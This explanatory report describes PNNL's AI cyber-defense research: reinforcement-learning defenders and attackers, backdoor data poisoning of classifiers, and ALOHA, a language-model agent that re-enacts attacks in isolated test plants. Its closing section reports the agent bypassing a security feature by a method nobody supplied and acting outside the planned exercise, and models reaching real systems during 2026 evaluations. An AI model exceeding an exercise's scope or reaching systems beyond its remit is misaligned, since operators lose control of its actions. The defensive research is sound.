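# Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's research on AI for cyber defense and on attacks against machine learning

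## The laboratory and the security problems it studies

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), founded in 1965, is a US Department of Energy research laboratory based in Richland, Washington. Battelle, a nonprofit research organization, operates it for the department with support from its Office of Science, according to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026). Its core fields are chemistry, Earth sciences, biology and data science. PNNL has also worked on cybersecurity for more than two decades, and now concentrates on trusted systems for critical infrastructure such as power lines, waterworks, pipelines and ports.

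Elena Peterson, a senior cybersecurity researcher at the laboratory, says in Federal News Network's *Pacific Northwest National Laboratory solving cyber's hard problems of today, tomorrow* that her colleagues look for problems five to ten years away. They try to fill gaps that private companies leave, without competing with them. They typically take an idea as far as a prototype and a patent, then look for a company to turn it into a product.

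### Operational technology and the test plants

Unlike an office network, infrastructure depends on operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. A programmable logic controller, for example, is a small rugged computer that might close a valve when a tank is full. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many such devices and sends commands back.

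This equipment is hard to protect. Patches for field controllers are slow and costly to install, according to PNNL's technology flyer *Shadow Figment*, so a known vulnerability can go unfixed for a long time. Operators also can't safely stage a practice attack on a plant that has to keep running. In *Automated Adversary Emulation for Cyber-Physical Systems via Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattacharya, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) warn that this could damage equipment and interrupt service at places like hospitals and power grids. They add that real break-ins at such sites have left little forensic evidence to learn from.

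PNNL therefore builds miniature plants in partnership with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. Their shared facility is called the Control Environment Laboratory Resource (CELR). The models combine scaled-down physical processes with the kinds of control hardware and software that working plants use, according to PNNL's *Control Environment Laboratory Resource*. PNNL has five models: a water treatment plant, a wastewater plant, a freight rail yard, a hydroelectric dam and a shipping port. Each is about the size of a ping-pong table, a PNNL engineer said in Ocean News' *Keeping Our Seaports Cyber-Secure*. Idaho National Laboratory, another Energy Department laboratory, hosts its own CELR platforms, MeriTalk reported.

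PNNL (2024) describes a typical training exercise. Staff invent a company with an organization chart and a network of real computers. An outside team scripts a sequence of attacks, which a "red team" carries out while the trainees, the "blue team", try to recognize and document them. The red team continues until the attack reaches the physical model, where water levels rise or fall, or the green lights that represent ultraviolet cleaning lamps flicker and go out.

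Researchers also use the models to test defensive tools. PNNL tested ALOHA, its 2026 program for automatically rebuilding attacks, on the water treatment model. That model has real control equipment but is far smaller than a city's water system.

### AI that defends and attacks on AI

One of PNNL's two lines of research on AI in security is building AI for defenders. Some of these programs choose countermeasures themselves, which researchers call autonomous cyber defense. The term has no single agreed definition, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). At a minimum, it means software that does some of a human defender's work, such as detecting malicious activity, hardening a network or helping it recover. Other programs perform adversary emulation, re-enacting an attack's steps in a test environment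 to see whether defenses hold.

Researchers also attack machine learning models to find out how an opponent could make them fail. This field is called adversarial machine learning.

The first argument for AI defenders is the size of the systems they would protect. PNNL (2021) says that thousands of devices work together to deliver electricity and clean water, and that any of them could be a target. It cites the 2015 attack that took down large parts of Ukraine's electric grid and the 2021 hack of the Colonial Pipeline, which affected gasoline supplies along the US East Coast. False readings alone could shut off electricity, overheat a building or change the concentration of chemicals in a water supply.

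A defensive program also depends on readings and alerts. An attacker who can falsify them may be able to steer the program's response, and one who can access its training data may be able to weaken it before anyone installs it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber System Defense under Dynamic Adversarial Uncertainties*, Dutta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2023) trained a program to defend a simulated network. They list vulnerability to adversarial noise and data poisoning among the practical challenges that remain for their method.

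At a 2024 CSET workshop on AI in critical infrastructure, PNNL researcher Luke Richards warned that using AI across both office systems and operational technology could leak information between them. His colleague Marisa DeCillis pointed to small utilities, especially rural ones, that struggle to hire anyone with the skills to protect an AI system (PNNL, 2024).

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The *state* is the situation the program faces, and an *action* is one of the things it can do there. After each action, the program receives a *reward*, a number that is positive for a good result and negative for a bad one. The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to each state, and training is meant to improve it.

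PNNL's *Cybersecurity Defenders Are Expanding Their AI Toolbox* (2023) compares reinforcement learning to a child doing chores. The state is a sink full of dishes, and the actions are washing them or playing. A playdate afterwards is a positive reward, and losing the use of a tablet is a negative one. The policy is the habit the child eventually settles into.

The comparison leaves out the delayed effects of actions. An action that brings a low reward now may lead to higher rewards several steps later. If the program receives reward *r*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* at step *t*, the best policy therefore maximizes the expected sum of these rewards from the first step to the last. Training also has to balance exploration, trying actions whose results are uncertain, against exploitation, repeating actions that have worked. *Deep* reinforcement learning uses neural networks to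 estimate values or choose actions, which helps when there are too many states to list in a table.

The same method can train a program to attack or defend. Dutta and colleagues reward a program for stopping an intruder without interrupting too much legitimate work, while Bhattacharya and colleagues reward one for attacking a simulated building and making its occupants uncomfortable.

### ATT&CK and attack paths

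MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of how attackers behave, maintained by the nonprofit MITRE Corporation. It separates tactics, which are an attacker's goals, from techniques, which are ways of reaching them. For example, gaining initial access to a network is a tactic, and sending someone a malicious link is a technique for doing it.

An attack path is one sequence of techniques leading from first access to the attacker's final goal. A simple path might begin with a phishing message. The recipient opens a file, which installs a program that restarts whenever the computer does. The program then changes system settings to avoid detection, receives commands from outside, collects documents and sends them out. The attacker has other options at several points. For example, in the version of ATT&CK that Dutta and colleagues use, an attacker may follow the running of the file by modifying either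 the registry, where Windows stores its settings, or a system process. A defender who prepares for only one of these can miss the other.

### Evasion and data poisoning

Attacks on machine learning models can happen at different stages. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a finished model to make the model give a wrong answer. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) tried this on an image classifier, a model that names the object in a picture, by projecting light onto the scene in front of the camera.

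In data poisoning, the attacker acts earlier, altering the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied one form of it, the backdoor, in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*. A backdoor is a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

Evasion requires some influence over the model's inputs while it is in use, whereas poisoning requires access to its training data, perhaps long before the attack takes effect. Truong and colleagues note that developers commonly start from large public datasets, some of uncertain origin. A model that resists altered inputs may still contain a backdoor, so developers have to test for evasion and backdoors separately.

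Both PNNL studies attacked image classifiers rather than the controls of a power or water plant. Their relevance to infrastructure depends on learned models being vulnerable in general, and neither study tested that relevance directly.

### Decoys and vulnerability databases

PNNL's Shadow Figment is a decoy system that lures intruders away from real industrial controls. A machine learning model learns from the real plant's behavior so that the decoy can respond plausibly. If an intruder switches off a fan in the simulated server room, for example, the decoy reports slower airflow and a rising temperature. Thomas Edgar, who led its development, described it as a way to give defenders more time and said it should be one part of a broader defense. By June 2021, PNNL had licensed the technology to the security company Attivo Networks.

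The other project links public databases that defenders otherwise have to search separately. One lists more than 200,000 software vulnerabilities, another sorts weaknesses into about 1,000 types, and a third describes more than 500 attack patterns. Fewer than 1 percent of the vulnerabilities had links to specific attacks when PNNL's *New AI Model Aims to Plug Key Gap in Cybersecurity Readiness* (2023) appeared. In *V2W-BERT* (2021), Siddhartha Shankar Das, a Purdue University doctoral student and former PNNL intern, and his colleagues used a language model to connect vulnerabilities to weakness types, and they later added attack patterns.

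*Towards Automatic Mapping of Vulnerabilities to Attack Patterns using Large Language Models* (Das, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) reports 87 percent accuracy in linking vulnerabilities to weaknesses and 80 percent in linking weaknesses to attack patterns. A defender needs both links to be right, which would happen about 70 percent of the time if the errors were independent. The cybersecurity expert who validated the results was a member of the team, and the researchers called for wider testing.

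PNNL's own security staff now make daily use of MERU (Multimodal Entity Relationship Unification), a descendant of this work, to decide which threats to deal with first, according to PNNL's *AI Effort Moves from Novelty to Front Lines* (2026). The laboratory calls the early results promising but gives no figures for them.

### Funding and the Center for AI

Much of the money came from the Laboratory Directed Research and Development program, through which PNNL chooses projects to support from its own budget. The program paid for the 2018 light projection study through its Analysis in Motion initiative. It also supports Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science (MARS), which develops AI models whose reasoning scientists can interpret, according to PNNL's *Mathematics for Artificial Reasoning in Science*. MARS sponsored the 2020 building study and part of the 2023 network defense study.

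The Energy Department's Office of Science funded the rest of the network defense study through its advanced computing research program and also supported the vulnerability-linking work. ALOHA received funding from a newer internal program, the Generative AI for Science, Energy, and Security investment. Anthropic, which makes the language model ALOHA uses, took part as a partner, but PNNL does not name it as a funder.

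The laboratory set up the Center for AI @PNNL in December 2023 to advance AI in its traditional areas of science, national security and energy, according to Cosmic Log's *Pacific Northwest National Lab creates a new AI center* (2023). The center conducts AI research, recruits and trains staff, advises projects and coordinates partnerships. PNNL lists Court Corley, its chief scientist for AI, as director. In 2024 the center's federal partner was the Energy Department's Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security and Technology initiative. As of late 2026, PNNL instead links the center to the Genesis Mission, the department's program for speeding up research with AI, and includes secure energy grids among its contributions.

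### The main studies, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | Nichols and Jasper | Evasion of an image classifier with projected light |
| April 2020 | Truong and colleagues | Backdoors in image classifiers |
| November 2020 | Bhattacharya and colleagues | Automated attacks on a simulated building |
| February 2021 | *V2W-BERT* | Links from vulnerabilities to weakness types |
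| June 2021 | Shadow Figment (PNNL) | Decoys for industrial control systems |
| November 2022 | Das and colleagues | Links from vulnerabilities to attack patterns |
| February 2023 | Dutta and colleagues | Reinforcement learning for network defense |
| January 2026 | ALOHA (PNNL) | Attack reconstruction with a language model |
| March 2026 | MERU (PNNL) | Threat information for PNNL's own network |

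The network defense study is often misdated. Its reference list includes web pages last accessed on November 9, 2022, which dates the writing to late 2022. It was published in February 2023, and the team presented the work on February 14 at a workshop of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in Washington, D.C. PNNL announced it two days later.

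## Training a program to defend a network

In a 2023 study, Dutta and colleagues tried to train a program to stop an intruder who had already entered a network. They built a simulator in which an attacker moves step by step toward stealing data or shutting down services, while a defender chooses one countermeasure at each step. They trained defenders with four reinforcement learning methods and tested them on attack paths left out of training.

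### The simulated attack

The simulator includes seven ATT&CK tactics and 15 techniques. The attacker begins with reconnaissance or initial access and wins by reaching the last tactic, impact or exfiltration. To complete a tactic, the attacker has to succeed with one of that tactic's techniques. It never loses progress.

The state is only the attacker's position. There are 17 possible states: one for each technique, one for the start and one for a failed attack. The "network" here is therefore a set of attack steps, with no computers or connections represented.

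The defender has 23 actions. It can do nothing, or react by removing every process connected with the attacker's last move. The other 21 actions are proactive, and each blocks certain operations before the attacker can use them. Restricting changes to the registry, for example, can keep a malicious program from starting automatically or from altering settings to hide itself. Blocking an operation can also disrupt legitimate programs that need it.

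The defender also has to work from imperfect alerts. Dutta and colleagues created three attackers, and the alerts are less accurate for the more capable ones:

| Attacker | Chance that an unblocked attempt succeeds | Failed attempts allowed | Alerts that give the right position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 75% | 4 | 85% |
| Middle | 85% | 5 | 75% |
| Strongest | 95% | 7 | 65% |

At each step, the simulator checks whether the defender's action blocks the attacker's attempt. If it doesn't, the attacker's skill determines the chance that the attempt succeeds. The defender wins when the attacker runs out of allowed failures. The researchers generated every possible path through the attack steps and used 80 percent of them for training and 20 percent for testing.

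### How the program learns

One of the four methods was a deep Q-network (DQN), in which a neural network estimates the long-run reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. After each action, the program receives a reward *r* and sees the next state *s′*. It then corrects its estimate:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The maximum is over all the actions *a′* available in the next state. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and the learning rate α sets the size of each correction. For DQN, the researchers chose γ = 0.8 and α = 0.01. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is −1 and the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 5. The reward plus the discounted future value is −1 + 0.8 × 5 = 3, so the estimate rises from 2 to 2.01.

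The program stores its experiences and learns from random batches of them. Early in training it chooses actions at random, but by the end it does so only 4 percent of the time.

The other three were actor-critic methods, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) waits for several parallel learners to finish before updating the policy, while its asynchronous version (A3C) updates as soon as any of them finishes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far the policy can change in one update.

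All four learned from the same reward:

*R* = −*p* × *I* − *v* × *I* − *C*

Here *p* is the probability that the attacker will reach its goal from its current position, and *I* is the damage it would do there. *v* is −1 if the defender has just won and 0 otherwise, so the middle part acts as a bonus for winning. *C* is the cost of the defender's action, including any interruption of legitimate work.

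Suppose the damage is 100 and the cost of a block is 5. If the block holds the attacker at a position with a 30 percent chance of success, the reward is −30 − 5 = −35. If the defender does nothing and the attacker advances to a position with a 60 percent chance, the reward is −60, so blocking is better. If the block ends the attack, *p* falls to zero and the reward is 100 − 5 = 95. The balance between security and disruption therefore depends on the values the researchers assign to damage and cost.

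### Test results

DQN performed best against all three attackers. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of attacks stopped by the third tactic, defense evasion, and the second is the percentage stopped before the final tactic:

| Method | Weakest attacker | Middle attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 79.6 / 93.3 | 82.0 / 95.0 | 57.3 / 84.1 |
| PPO | 71.3 / 87.9 | 32.9 / 58.5 | 41.9 / 63.2 |
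| A3C | 68.8 / 89.4 | 53.5 / 66.7 | 18.5 / 42.8 |
| A2C | 51.3 / 76.9 | 60.5 / 80.0 | 26.2 / 51.9 |

PNNL announced that the method had stopped attackers "up to 95 percent of the time". That figure is for the middle attacker, and the result against the strongest attacker was about 11 points lower. Dark Reading's *Researchers Create an AI Cyber Defender That Reacts to Attackers* also gives a figure of 97 percent, which doesn't match any result in the table.

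DQN did slightly better against the middle attacker than against the weakest, which is odd. The difference is only 1.7 points and could be chance, but the researchers don't report how much results varied between training runs. DQN's lead over the other methods is much larger. Dutta and colleagues write that the next-best method had a success rate of about 50 percent against the strongest attacker, but their table lists PPO at 63.2 percent, which makes DQN's lead 21 points instead of about 34.

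There is a similar problem with A2C. The researchers report that A2C learned best against the two stronger attackers at a learning rate of 0.0005, then say that they "therefore" tested it at 0.005. This may be a typo. If it isn't, they tested A2C at a worse setting than the best one they found.

A2C also did much worse in testing than in training. With the settings reported for the test, it had won 95 percent of training episodes against the weakest attacker and up to 80 percent against the strongest. On unseen paths made from the same 15 techniques, it won 76.9 and 51.9 percent, respectively.

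### Comparison with a simpler defender

Dutta and colleagues compared four learning methods with each other, but not with a defender that does nothing or follows a fixed rule. Some attacks would have failed with no defense, because the attacker sometimes uses up its allowed failures.

A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that the attacker needs seven successes, one for each tactic, and that every attempt is independent. The weakest attacker then loses if at least four of its first ten attempts fail. For the middle attacker it is five of the first 11, and for the strongest it is seven of the first 13. The first two columns of results below are illustrations, not findings of the study:

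| Attacker | Defender does nothing | Defender blocks half of all attempts | DQN in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 22% | 96% | 93.3% |
| Middle | 2% | 87% | 95.0% |
| Strongest | Almost 0% | 57% | 84.1% |

DQN almost certainly did far better than no defense. But against the weakest attacker, a defender that blocked only half of all attempts would have done about as well as DQN. In this calculation, a defender would have to block about 61 percent of attempts to match DQN's result against the strongest attacker, so that result is more impressive than the publicized 95 percent.

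These numbers are sensitive to how many failures end an attack. In one passage, the researchers write that the middle attacker "tolerates" up to five failures, which could mean that the sixth ends the attack. If every attacker gets one extra failure, the do-nothing defender's success against the weakest attacker falls from 22 to 11 percent.

A fixed rule might also interrupt more legitimate work than DQN does. A fair comparison would run both in the same simulator and report interruptions separately from attacks stopped. The study combines interruptions and stopped attacks in a single reward, on which DQN earned 77, 77.2 and 60.7 percent of the best possible score. Earning the best possible score would require stopping every attack at the start.

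### Unfamiliar attackers and networks

The test paths were new to the defender but came from the same attack graph as the training paths. An attacker could try a different procedure after a failure, but unlike the defender, it didn't learn over many episodes. The test therefore measured how well the defender handled new combinations of familiar moves.

The problem was also small. Its 17 states and 23 actions make only 391 state-action pairs to evaluate, few enough to list in a table. A real network could have thousands of machines, each in its own condition. Dutta and colleagues describe learning in large state and action spaces and explaining the program's decisions as open problems. Their simulator was not public, so outsiders couldn't rerun the test with other attackers.

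Samrat Chatterjee told Dark Reading that creating a product was not the main motivation for the research. His coauthor Arnab Bhattacharya said in PNNL's announcement that AI can be good at defending against one strategy but is worse at understanding all the approaches an attacker might take. He said AI was "nowhere near" replacing human analysts.

Some evidence for Bhattacharya's point comes from the CAGE Challenge, a public competition to build programs that defend a simulated company network. Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues entered six trained defenders, and their best one took second place (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). The simulator models individual machines, and the organizers supplied simple defenders for comparison. A perfect score is zero, and defenders lose points as the attacker gains access or when they restore a machine. Over the whole contest, doing nothing scored −3,112, a rule that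 only restored machines scored −824, and the team's best defender scored −57.

The team then changed one of the attackers so that it could break into machines it already controlled. The attacker wasted some of its turns this way, and the simple defenders did better against it. But five of the six trained defenders did worse, with losses growing by 11 to 65 percent. The sixth, which used one policy to choose an action and another to choose its target, improved by 27 percent.

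Part of what the trained defenders had learned was specific to the old attacker, but they still lost only about 25 to 42 points against the changed one, compared with 175 for the restore-only rule.

Changes to the network could be more damaging. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, one leading defender's total losses roughly tripled, from 59 to 184 points. It had learned what to expect from each named machine, and some of its usual decoys no longer worked. When the team only added new routes between machines, losses rose by at most 43 percent, and one defender improved slightly. The team considers this case more realistic, since an organization usually knows its machines better than it knows all the paths between them.

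For someone judging the PNNL defender, an informative test would therefore change the attacker's habits and the available techniques, not just their order.

### Safety rules and reward design

A program that learns by trial and error can do harm while it learns. *Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) describes an attempt to prevent this by checking each action against a set of requirements. The program uses a solver, software that determines whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all be true at once.

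If an action would break a requirement, the program does not carry it out, but receives a penalty and chooses again. Some effects are clear only afterwards, so a second check follows each allowed action. Because enforcement is separate from learning, operators can add a rule without redesigning the learning method.

The researchers tested this on simulated industrial systems with 100 and 200 devices. An attacker spread from device to device and won by controlling half of them. The defender adjusted the number of active detectors and the level of suspicion at which it wiped and reinstalled a device. It had to stay within an energy limit, keep a minimum number of detectors on each device and avoid wiping too many healthy devices.

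Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee report that the defender won in 99 percent of cases. This figure cannot be compared with the 95 percent from 2023, because the attackers, the actions and the conditions for winning differed. They also ran the program without the advance check, which gives a more useful comparison. With the check, the program earned 17 to 70 percent more reward, depending on the attacker. But the solver can only enforce requirements that someone has written down or that the program has worked out from experience, and the program may have to encounter the same harm several times to work one out.

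Experts normally write the reward by hand. In a later PNNL paper, *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues gave this task to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model made by Anthropic. They supplied a description of the simulator and the existing rewards, then asked for changes that would make the defender more proactive or the attacker more aggressive. The language model proposes reward values, which experts can revise, and PPO then uses them to train a separate defender.

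The simulated network has 15 machines in three sections. The defender can place a decoy, remove one or do nothing, and the attacker can't tell decoys from real machines. In the original scoring design, the defender loses 20 points for placing a decoy and none for doing nothing. In one of the new designs, the defender gains 20 points for placing a decoy, plus a recurring 2 points, and loses 5 for doing nothing. In another, the defender loses 5 points for either choice, but the decoy has a smaller recurring penalty, to represent a defender with limited resources.

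Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that such rewards can produce effective defenses against attackers with different habits. Comparing the defenders by their scores would be misleading, because one that earns 20 points per decoy will score higher than one that loses 20, even if both stop the same attacks. A fair comparison needs a common measure, such as how many real machines the attacker reaches. The attacker in this study still follows a scripted sequence of steps.

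### Autonomous defense in 2026

CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense*, which predates the 2025 study, described trained defenders as "still rudimentary" but the obstacles as surmountable. Researchers are still working on the basic parts of the method, and three papers from 2026 address problems that also affect the PNNL studies. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* covers rewards, *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* covers training environments, and *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees* covers attackers whose abilities change.

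PNNL's results for programs that choose their own countermeasures come from simulations. On its own network, the laboratory uses AI in a more limited role. MERU, a threat-ranking system developed by a team under Mahantesh Halappanavar, a coauthor of the 2023 study, sends security staff updated information several times a day. According to PNNL, it also maps likely attacks and ways to stop them, but people decide what to do. A mistaken ranking may waste an analyst's time or delay a repair, but a program that blocks something by mistake could interrupt a working system immediately.

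PNNL is also developing a more active defense for the electric grid. Its Physically Aware Cyber Platform uses machine learning to recognize attacks such as false commands and false data, according to SIGNAL Media's *Researchers Apply AI To Defend Against Stuxnet-Like Cyber Attacks*. A program trained by reinforcement learning then blocks the malicious traffic or sends data over a safer route. The article gives no test results for it.

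### Protecting industrial controllers

PNNL and the Georgia Institute of Technology have taken a different approach to protecting programmable logic controllers. The research began in 2020, two years before they launched their joint Institute for Cybersecurity and Resilient Infrastructure Studies (ICARIS).

Danny Herrera, PNNL's codirector of ICARIS, described two kinds of attack to SIGNAL Media. An attacker can rewrite the controller's rules, so a gas valve with a safety limit of five accepts a higher value. An attacker can also falsify the sensor readings, so the controller treats dangerous conditions as safe.

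The team uses AI to translate a controller's specifications into temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. A rule might require that whenever pressure exceeds five, the valve must open within two seconds and stay open until the pressure falls below four. Software can convert such a rule into a state machine and check the controller's behavior against it. Herrera said that people now have to translate the specifications for each controller, and that the goal is for AI to do this quickly for many controllers at once.

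An engineer can read a temporal logic rule, unlike a neural network's policy. Researchers can also prove that the monitoring software implements the rule correctly. That proof doesn't guarantee that the AI translated the specification correctly, so someone still has to check the rule. False sensor readings are a harder problem, since a rule that relies on one sensor may not detect them. To catch them, a rule would have to compare the reading with other evidence, such as the flow through the valve.

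The partners planned to release the results of their five-year study in late November, apparently in 2025. In February 2026, PNNL published Nazir, Adetola and Litchfield (2026), *Resilience Through Data-Driven, Intelligent Designed Control*, a report on work with Georgia Tech's research institute. The report appears to be from the same project because it has the same partners, the same temporal logic method and almost the same name as the initiative. However, its abstract doesn't mention AI or programmable logic controllers.

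Nazir and colleagues describe rules for detecting intrusions in source code and control algorithms and for predicting their effects. They also developed a way to test the approach on a realistic example of a computer-controlled physical system. The abstract reports better prediction of an attack's impact, but doesn't give the size of the improvement, the detection rate or the number of false alarms. Herrera said the next step would be to try the research on a test bed at Southern Company, an electric and gas utility, where system operators could judge whether it would be useful.

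## Rebuilding attacks automatically to test defenses

PNNL's trained defenders faced only simulated attackers. An organization can test its real defenses more directly by running a known attack against a copy of its systems. Bhattacharya and colleagues distinguish this exercise, adversary emulation, from penetration testing, which looks for weaknesses that would let someone in. An emulation team carries an attack through to the end to see whether the defenders would notice the intruder and contain the damage.

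Preparing such an exercise is slow. Loc Truong, a PNNL data scientist, says that defenders usually receive only a text document about an attack, which someone has to turn into working steps. A complex attack may have 100 steps, and programmers may search through hundreds of tools to rebuild the attack and its environment. Caldera, MITRE's open-source software for running emulated attacks, automates part of the work, but people still enter many settings by hand and fix new errors that appear in repeated runs. PNNL estimates that the process can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A company that has paid that much has little incentive to share the result with others that might face the same attack.

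Few ready-made scenarios are available. MITRE released only 14 in its library of attack evaluations between 2019 and 2025, according to *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

### A learned attacker in a simulated building

In 2020, Bhattacharya and colleagues trained a program to find its own attack on a building's temperature controls. They began with an attack graph, a map in which each point is something the attacker can control and each line is a way to get from one point to another. Their "hybrid" graph also includes physical equipment, with equations for how it behaves.

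The graph has four computer nodes and one physical node, which represents a single zone of the building. Five possible break-in steps connect them, with success rates from 50 to 90 percent. Each attempt subtracts 0.1 points from the attacker's score, and each success adds one point. The attacker never loses access it has gained, and an attack lasts 48 time steps.

Once it reaches the zone, the attacker can falsify the temperature reading. It earns a point for each degree that the room is outside the comfort range of 23 to 25°C, and loses 0.5*a*² points for changing the reading by *a* degrees. A false reading gets through half the time at first, but the chance falls by ten percentage points every ten time steps.

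The room's temperature changes according to this equation:

*x′* = *x* + 0.01*m*(*z* − *x*) + 0.1(*w* − *x*)

Here *x* is the room's temperature now and *x′* is its temperature at the next step. *w* is the temperature outside, *z* is the temperature of the air from the cooling system, and *m* is the airflow. If the reading is above 25°C, the system blows in air at 15°C. The airflow increases with the reading, up to a maximum of 10 at 26°C or more.

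Suppose the room is at 26°C and it is 28°C outside. With an honest reading, the next temperature is 26 + 0.1 × (15 − 26) + 0.1 × (28 − 26) = 25.1°C. If the attacker lowers the reading to 25°C, the cooling stays off and the room warms to 26.2°C. Lowering it to 24°C has the same effect at four times the cost:

| Reading | Airflow | Next room temperature | Attacker's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26°C (honest) | 10 | 25.1°C | 0 |
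| 25°C | 0 | 26.2°C | 0.5 |
| 24°C | 0 | 26.2°C | 2.0 |

The attacker scores 1.2 points when the room is at 26.2°C. With a 50 percent chance of success, the one-degree change gains an average of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 points, and the two-degree change loses 1.4. Lowering the reading by only 0.6 degrees is better than either. It leaves the cooling on at reduced strength and the room at 25.76°C, for an average gain of 0.2 points. These figures leave out later effects, such as the room starting the next step warmer.

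### Planning ahead against acting greedily

The study compared three attackers. The greedy attacker selects promising ways in, then takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The other two use reinforcement learning to account for later rewards as well. Approximate dynamic programming (ADP) uses the building's equations and the success rates to estimate the future value of each situation. The actor-critic attacker has neither and learns by trial and error. The researchers trained these two on 50,000 simulated attacks, then tested all three on 10,000 more.

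The greedy attacker took an average of 10.7 time steps to reach the room's controls, compared with 8.4 for ADP and 8.7 for actor-critic. It spent time on break-in steps that earned points but didn't bring it closer to the room.

These times are longer than expected from the published success rates. At those rates, an attacker that took the shortest route and repeated each step until it worked would need about 4.7 time steps on average. The main text doesn't explain the difference, so the ranking of the three attackers is more informative than the times.

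The researchers also varied how finely the attacker could adjust the reading, from five choices between −2 and +2 degrees to 37. The table gives the mean net reward, which is the attacker's points minus its costs:

| Number of choices | Greedy | ADP | Actor-critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.09 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 13 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
| 21 | 6.3 | 8.03 | 7.9 |
| 29 | 6.37 | 8.06 | 8.0 |
| 37 | 6.39 | 8.09 | 7.96 |

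With 37 choices, ADP earned 27 percent more than the greedy attacker. Most of its improvement came between five and 13 choices. This fits the worked example, since an attacker limited to whole degrees often has to make a bigger change than it needs.

The actor-critic result is more relevant to real attacks because intruders rarely know the equations that describe a building. The method came within 2 percent of ADP's score, although its results varied more. It still needed 50,000 practice attacks, so someone had to build a simulator first.

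The published test in PNNL's *Machine Learning to Automate Red Teaming for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) used one zone and one temperature equation, though the paper describes the simulated environment as "high-fidelity". Bhattacharya and colleagues call their attack graph a proof of concept. The attacker knew the whole graph, and the defenses followed a fixed schedule without reacting to the attacker.

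All three attackers in the study tended to hold the temperature reading near the edge of the comfort range while the real temperature was outside it. Building operators can look for this pattern, and a second thermometer could expose it, provided the attacker didn't control that one too.

### How ALOHA rebuilds an attack

The 2020 program finds an attack from equations that describe a system, while PNNL's newer program, ALOHA (Agentic LLMs for Offensive Heuristic Automation), needs the attack described in words. Truong, the first author of the 2020 backdoor study, leads the ALOHA project. He received funding in late 2024 and had an early prototype in early 2025, according to IT Brew's *ALOHA tool uses GenAI to emulate adversaries*.

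ALOHA connects a language model to Caldera and to the machines under test. PNNL's researchers also wrote a "scaffold", software that gives the model ready-made tools for acting on a network. An exercise works like this:

1. A defender enters a description of the attack in plain English.
2. The model turns the description into a sequence of steps.
3. ALOHA works with Caldera to run the steps against the target in an isolated, offline environment.
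4. If a step fails, the model uses the error to try a repair or another method.
5. The defenders change their protections and run the attack again.

In a demonstration for IT Brew, Truong asked ALOHA to find a test machine's network address. The first command didn't work, so ALOHA used a different command to get the address. Truong said the latest version also suggests defenses.

Defenders need to rerun the attack because they can't tell from a written report whether a new protection works. If the attack succeeds the first time and then fails at the step they changed, they have some evidence that the change helped. They also need to check that the second run didn't fail for an unrelated reason, such as a lost connection.

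### The water plant test

In summer 2025, PNNL tested ALOHA with Claude Sonnet 4 on the miniature water treatment plant it runs for CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps. In announcing the results on January 8, 2026, PNNL said that "defending against" this attack took three hours and compared this with the weeks that most systems would need to "reconstruct" it. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* gives three hours as the time for reconstruction alone and attributes the estimate to PNNL.

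Reconstruction ends when there is a working copy of the attack. Defending a plant also requires finding out why the attack worked, choosing a fix, installing it without interrupting the water supply and testing it. Anthropic's description is safer because it compares times for the same task. The "weeks" are still an estimate, not the measured time a human team took to rebuild the same attack.

A few years ago, someone leaked a 30- to 40-page playbook for the Conti ransomware, which encrypts victims' files. Kristopher Willis, a PNNL cybersecurity researcher on the project, said in SIGNAL Media's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* that it took a person 20 to 30 days to build and check the playbook's techniques, and that ALOHA does this in about an hour.

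### When the model finds another way

In one run of the water plant test, a tool the researchers had supplied to bypass a security feature failed. Claude detected the failure and used a different known method to reach the same goal. Truong told SIGNAL Media of a similar case in which a lost connection kept ALOHA from downloading a file the team had prepared. ALOHA continued without the file and, in Truong's words, did "something outside of what we originally planned".

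This is useful because real attackers also try another method when one fails. A defense that stops only the method in the report may give false confidence.

It also makes isolation necessary. Nobody can predict every action of a program that finds its own substitutes, and on a connected network one of those actions could affect a machine outside the exercise. According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in summer 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

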